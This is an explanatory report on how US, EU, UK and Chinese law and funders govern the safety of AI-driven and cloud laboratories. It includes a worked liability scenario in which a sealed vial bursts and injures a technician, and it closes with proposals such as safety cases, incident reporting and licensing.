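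Federal OSHA does not protect employees of state and local governments. According to OSHA's *State Plans*, 21 states and Puerto Rico run approved programmes for both private and public workers, and six states and the US Virgin Islands run programmes for public workers only. In the other 23 states, including Texas, staff at a public university have only the protection the state chooses to provide. California has its own programme, so Cal/OSHA could fine UCLA. *U.S. Work Laws and Regulations*, from ACOEM, a US association of occupational physicians, lists California, Michigan, Oregon and Washington as states with stricter standards than the federal ones. OSHA's rules generally do not cover students whom the university does not employ.

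### Machines and AI in the European Union

The EU's 1998 Chemical Agents Directive requires employers to assess the risks of fire and explosion as well as poisoning, and a new activity with hazardous chemicals may begin only after this assessment. The directive does not specify whether each experiment an optimizer chooses counts as a new activity. One assessment of the worst conditions in the search space would probably be enough, but a new reagent would require another.

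Several EU laws on products take effect over the next two years.

| Law | Applies from | Main gap for laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026 | Damage to equipment used only for work |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Research machines built for temporary laboratory use |
| AI Act, listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 | AI made solely for scientific research |
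| AI Act, AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Most duties for machinery |

The EU's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks and build in safeguards; EU Monitor's *Regulation 2023/1230* (2023) gives its dates. The official text on EUR-Lex excludes machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". A one-off robot that a university builds for a two-year project might qualify for this exclusion, but a pipetting robot from a catalogue would not, and a permanent automated facility probably would not. A laboratory that joins several machines into one system, or changes a machine's software in a way that creates a new hazard, can legally become the manufacturer and take on its duties.

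The regulation also requires an independent body to assess safety components that rely on machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". A camera system that decides when to stop a robot could fall under this requirement, but it is unclear whether a model that stops learning once installed counts as self-evolving.

The AI Act exempts AI systems and models that developers make and put into service solely for scientific research and development. This exemption would cover a university's own experiment-planning agent. A general-purpose model such as GPT-5 was not made only for research, so its developer must still meet the Act's duties for such models. The exemption would probably also not cover a planning agent that a company sells to both research and production laboratories.

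Even without the exemption, planning experiments is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list does include AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour, so a system like Chemist Eye, which checks whether people are wearing lab coats, might count as high-risk if managers used it to evaluate staff.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, gives developers of high-risk systems more time to comply with the EU AI Act by setting fixed new dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives the dates as December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, a delay of 16 months, and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, a delay of 12 months.

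The same law moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where fewer duties apply, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. EUROGIP, a French occupational risk body, concludes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that manufacturers will not in principle need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The Machinery Regulation will therefore be the main law governing the safety of AI-controlled laboratory robots in Europe. A robot that qualifies for that regulation's research exclusion could fall outside both laws, though workplace law would still apply to its owner.

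### The United Kingdom and China

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 protects employees and other people affected by an employer's work, including students and neighbours, whom OSHA's rules largely leave out. For genetically modified organisms, British regulations require a risk assessment, advice from people with suitable expertise, and notification of HSE. Work falls into four classes, and the most hazardous need HSE's consent. A closed loop that redesigns a microbe in every round could move the work into a higher class, so the laboratory has to assess the range of possible changes in advance.

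In 2024 China's education ministry told universities to grade their laboratories into four risk levels and manage the higher levels more strictly. The grade depends on the hazards in the room, regardless of whether people or robots do the work. The measures apply to universities such as Shanghai Jiao Tong, where AutoDNA runs. They do not cover private companies' laboratories, which are still subject to China's general laws on hazardous chemicals and biosafety.

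### What public funding requires

President Trump launched the US Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, directing the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, data and laboratories into a platform for AI-driven science. The order required the department to review within 240 days, by July 2026, which federal facilities could run AI-directed experiments and what technical and operational standards they would need. Its detailed conditions cover classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity, but set no chemical limits for an AI optimizer.

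The department's existing worker-safety rule fills much of this gap at its own sites. The rule binds the contractors who run the national laboratories, covers physical, chemical and biological hazards, and lets workers stop work when they discover an imminent danger. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which helps run the A-Lab, is one of these sites. A university partner working on its own campus would follow its state's rules instead.

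Funders can also set safety conditions in their contracts. CSB's *TTU Webinar Presentation* reports that the contract behind the Texas Tech project required approval of protocols that involved human subjects, animals or recombinant DNA, but not of those that involved explosives. US institutions that receive federal health funding for recombinant DNA research must have a biosafety committee review that research. A funder of autonomous laboratories could add a clause on runaway reactions and explosive mixtures without waiting for a new law.

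Participants in the 2024 Denver workshop proposed a national consortium of self-driving laboratories built around Department of Energy facilities. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that participants also wanted several layers of safety systems, automatic shutdown in abnormal conditions, and human supervision of critical decisions. The consortium could require these of its members, but the workshop report includes no plan for enforcing them.

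### How cloud laboratories govern themselves

Cloud laboratories control their risks partly through contracts, which can require customers to declare the hazards of any material they send, name a responsible person and pay for damage that a false declaration causes. A contract can also let the laboratory refuse or stop any run. Operators can limit customers to a fixed menu of operations, check each protocol against volume and temperature limits, and send unusual requests to a chemist. Two faulty plates in the GPT-5 project still passed Ginkgo's software check.

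Tobias and Wahab think commercial cloud laboratories probably guard against inappropriate use better than unattended laboratories with remote access, because a serious incident could ruin the business. They cite Coscientist's developers, who preferred fully monitored cloud laboratories to machines that are only connected to the internet. Both opinions mainly concern deliberate misuse, though screening for it could also catch honest mistakes.

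Cloud laboratories also have a commercial reason to accept doubtful work. Subscriptions start at around $50,000 a month, so a laboratory that loses a customer by refusing a protocol gives up at least $600,000 a year. No cloud laboratory appears to publish how many protocols it refuses, or why, so outsiders can't tell how strict the review is. Even a published refusal rate would be hard to interpret, because a low rate could mean either that customers are careful or that reviewers miss problems. An outside auditor could test a laboratory's review by submitting deliberately faulty protocols, a method that can also test individual reviewers.

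### A burst vial and an injured technician

Suppose a small biotechnology company licenses a language-model agent from a software maker and uses it to order a reaction from a cloud laboratory. The reaction gives off gas, but the agent's protocol has the robot seal the vials, and the order does not mention the gas. The laboratory's software checks volumes and chemical compatibility, but not whether a reaction produces gas. When the run ends, the heating machine unlocks its door while the vials are still under pressure. A technician lifts out the rack, a vial bursts, and glass injures her eye.

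The laboratory is the injured worker's employer, so in most US states workers' compensation would pay her medical costs and part of her wages without proof of fault. In return, she generally cannot sue the laboratory unless it harmed her deliberately or an exception in state law applies. OSHA could also fine the laboratory up to $16,550 for a serious violation, the maximum in 2025. In the EU, liability depends on national law. Germany's accident insurance similarly shields employers, while a French employee can claim more if the employer knew or should have known of the danger and failed to prevent it. The laboratory's records would matter to such a claim, for example if they showed that an earlier vial had cracked and nobody had acted.

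**The customer.** The technician would have to show that the customer's carelessness caused her injury. The strongest evidence would be that nobody at the company read the protocol, or that a chemist would have known about the gas. The customer could not shift the blame to the agent, because no legal system holds machines liable, as Tobias and Wahab note. A California law in force since January 2026 also bars defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. EU countries apply their own negligence rules, because in 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a common directive on AI liability. The customer's best defence is that it hired the laboratory for its expertise in running reactions safely.

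The software maker could be liable without proof of carelessness if the AI agent counts as a product, but US courts have not settled whether software does. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims over a chatbot app go ahead, but that was an early ruling in one case. If the agent is not a product, the technician has to prove that the maker was negligent. The maker would point to its warning that an expert must check every protocol, and the technician would answer that the maker sold the agent for running experiments with little supervision.

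The new EU directive settles the first issue by treating software, including AI, as a product. An agent's maker is liable for injury if the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect. However, the directive does not treat mere information as a product, so the maker could argue that the fault lay in the protocol's text. The technician would reply that the agent that wrote the text was defective. The directive also covers digital files that control machines to make a physical item, and a robot-readable synthesis might count as one. But the customer probably did not put the file on the market, because it sent the file only to have its own sample made.

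**The instrument maker.** In the US, the technician could argue that the machine's design was defective because a reasonable alternative existed, such as a door that stays locked until the vials cool. Cooling would not remove all the gas, so she would need to show that the locked door would have prevented the injury. She could also argue that the maker failed to warn about pressure. In the EU, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the laboratory had changed the machine's software so that the door opened earlier, it might count as the manufacturer as well as the employer.

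How a court divides the blame affects how much she can collect. Suppose her losses are 1 million dollars or euros, and the court assigns 50% of the blame to the laboratory, 30% to the customer and 20% to the software maker. In a US state where each defendant pays only its own share, she could collect $300,000 from the customer and $200,000 from the software maker. She would also have her workers' compensation, though the insurer might reclaim part of it from the award. Under the EU directive, a software maker that is liable for a defect owes the full €1 million even if others contributed, and must then try to recover their shares. It is unclear how this fits with national rules that shield employers.

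An EU court can order a company to disclose relevant records once a claim against it is plausible, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. Courts can also presume a defect when one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A software maker could defend itself better if it has kept the model version, prompt and output.

The contract between the customer and the laboratory may determine who ultimately pays, since customers often agree to cover certain losses. It cannot remove a technician's own rights, because the technician did not sign it.

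### Proposals for better oversight

**Safety cases** would require the operator to argue, with evidence, that the laboratory is safe within its stated domain. Britain required them for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. They suit closed loops because the argument covers a range of experiments, including ones the software has not yet chosen. But a safety case can become a formality. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people, found that its safety case had missed serious hazards and was full of errors. An outside reviewer with the power to reject the case would help, but few people understand reaction hazards, robots and language models well enough to review one.

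US employers must tell OSHA about a death within eight hours, and about a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye within 24 hours, but they have no general duty to report a burst vial that hurts nobody. A laboratory that has one accident every two years learns little from its own records, but forty such laboratories that pooled their reports would see about 20 accidents a year. The US Chemical Safety Board recommended that Texas Tech set up a system for reporting accidents and near misses, with a single authority responsible for making sure the problems were fixed. People report less if they expect punishment, so the confidential system that NASA runs for US aviation is a good model. Pilots who use it to report unintentional violations can usually avoid penalties.

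**Licensing** could depend on both the hazard and the software's freedom. One possible scheme would look like this:

| Work | People approve each run | Software chooses within approved limits | Software sets its own limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyes, buffers and harmless strains | No licence | No licence | Registration |
| Small amounts of toxic or flammable chemicals | No licence | Registration | Licence |
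| Explosives or dangerous pathogens | Existing permits | Licence | Not allowed |

Autonomy alone would be a poor basis for licensing because it does not measure danger. Licensing would also favour some kinds of laboratory over others. Canty and colleagues suggest that large central facilities may get certified more easily but will need more certificates, while small laboratories need fewer but may struggle to afford the required engineering controls. Cheap teaching robots could stay in the top row.

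**Professional codes** can change faster than laws. Tobias and Wahab want organisations such as the Laboratory Safety Institute to publish guides for self-driving laboratories, with sample hazard analyses and training materials. Codes work best when breaking them has consequences, as when an engineer can lose a licence. Chemists in most places don't need a licence, and many customers of a cloud laboratory may be programmers who don't belong to a chemical society. A cloud laboratory could require its customers to follow the code by contract.

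The proposals serve different purposes, so a government could combine them. It could start with incident reporting, because the reports would show which hazards justify requiring a licence, and require full safety cases only from laboratories that could hurt someone outside the building.

### Whether these laboratories need their own rules

The main argument for separate rules is that existing ones leave gaps. US laboratory law concentrates on toxic chemicals, but an optimization algorithm can move an experiment towards explosive conditions without anyone deciding to. The research exclusions in EU machinery and AI law are based on the assumption that a knowledgeable researcher is in charge, which may not be true in a cloud laboratory. Voluntary measures also put careful operators at a disadvantage when they refuse work that competitors accept.

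The case against special rules for autonomous laboratories is that employers' general duties already apply, and ether burns the same way whether a person or a program directs the experiment. Special rules would have to define "autonomous", and the field does not agree on how to count levels of autonomy. Operators could avoid the rules by having someone click "approve" before every run. There is also little evidence on accidents in these laboratories, so detailed rules written now might guard against the wrong accidents or lock in today's designs.

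For most hazards, the case for amending existing rules is stronger than the case for writing separate ones, because amended rules would also protect people who work by hand. A US requirement to assess explosion risks before increasing a batch would have applied to the students at Texas Tech as well as to a robot. Remote customers are the exception, since rules for ordinary laboratories rarely cover them. A short rule could require each order to name a person who has reviewed it and to list the expected heat, gas and hazards, and could require the laboratory to refuse incomplete orders. Tobias and Wahab would also consider making technical safeguards mandatory, but only after evidence shows that they clearly improve safety.
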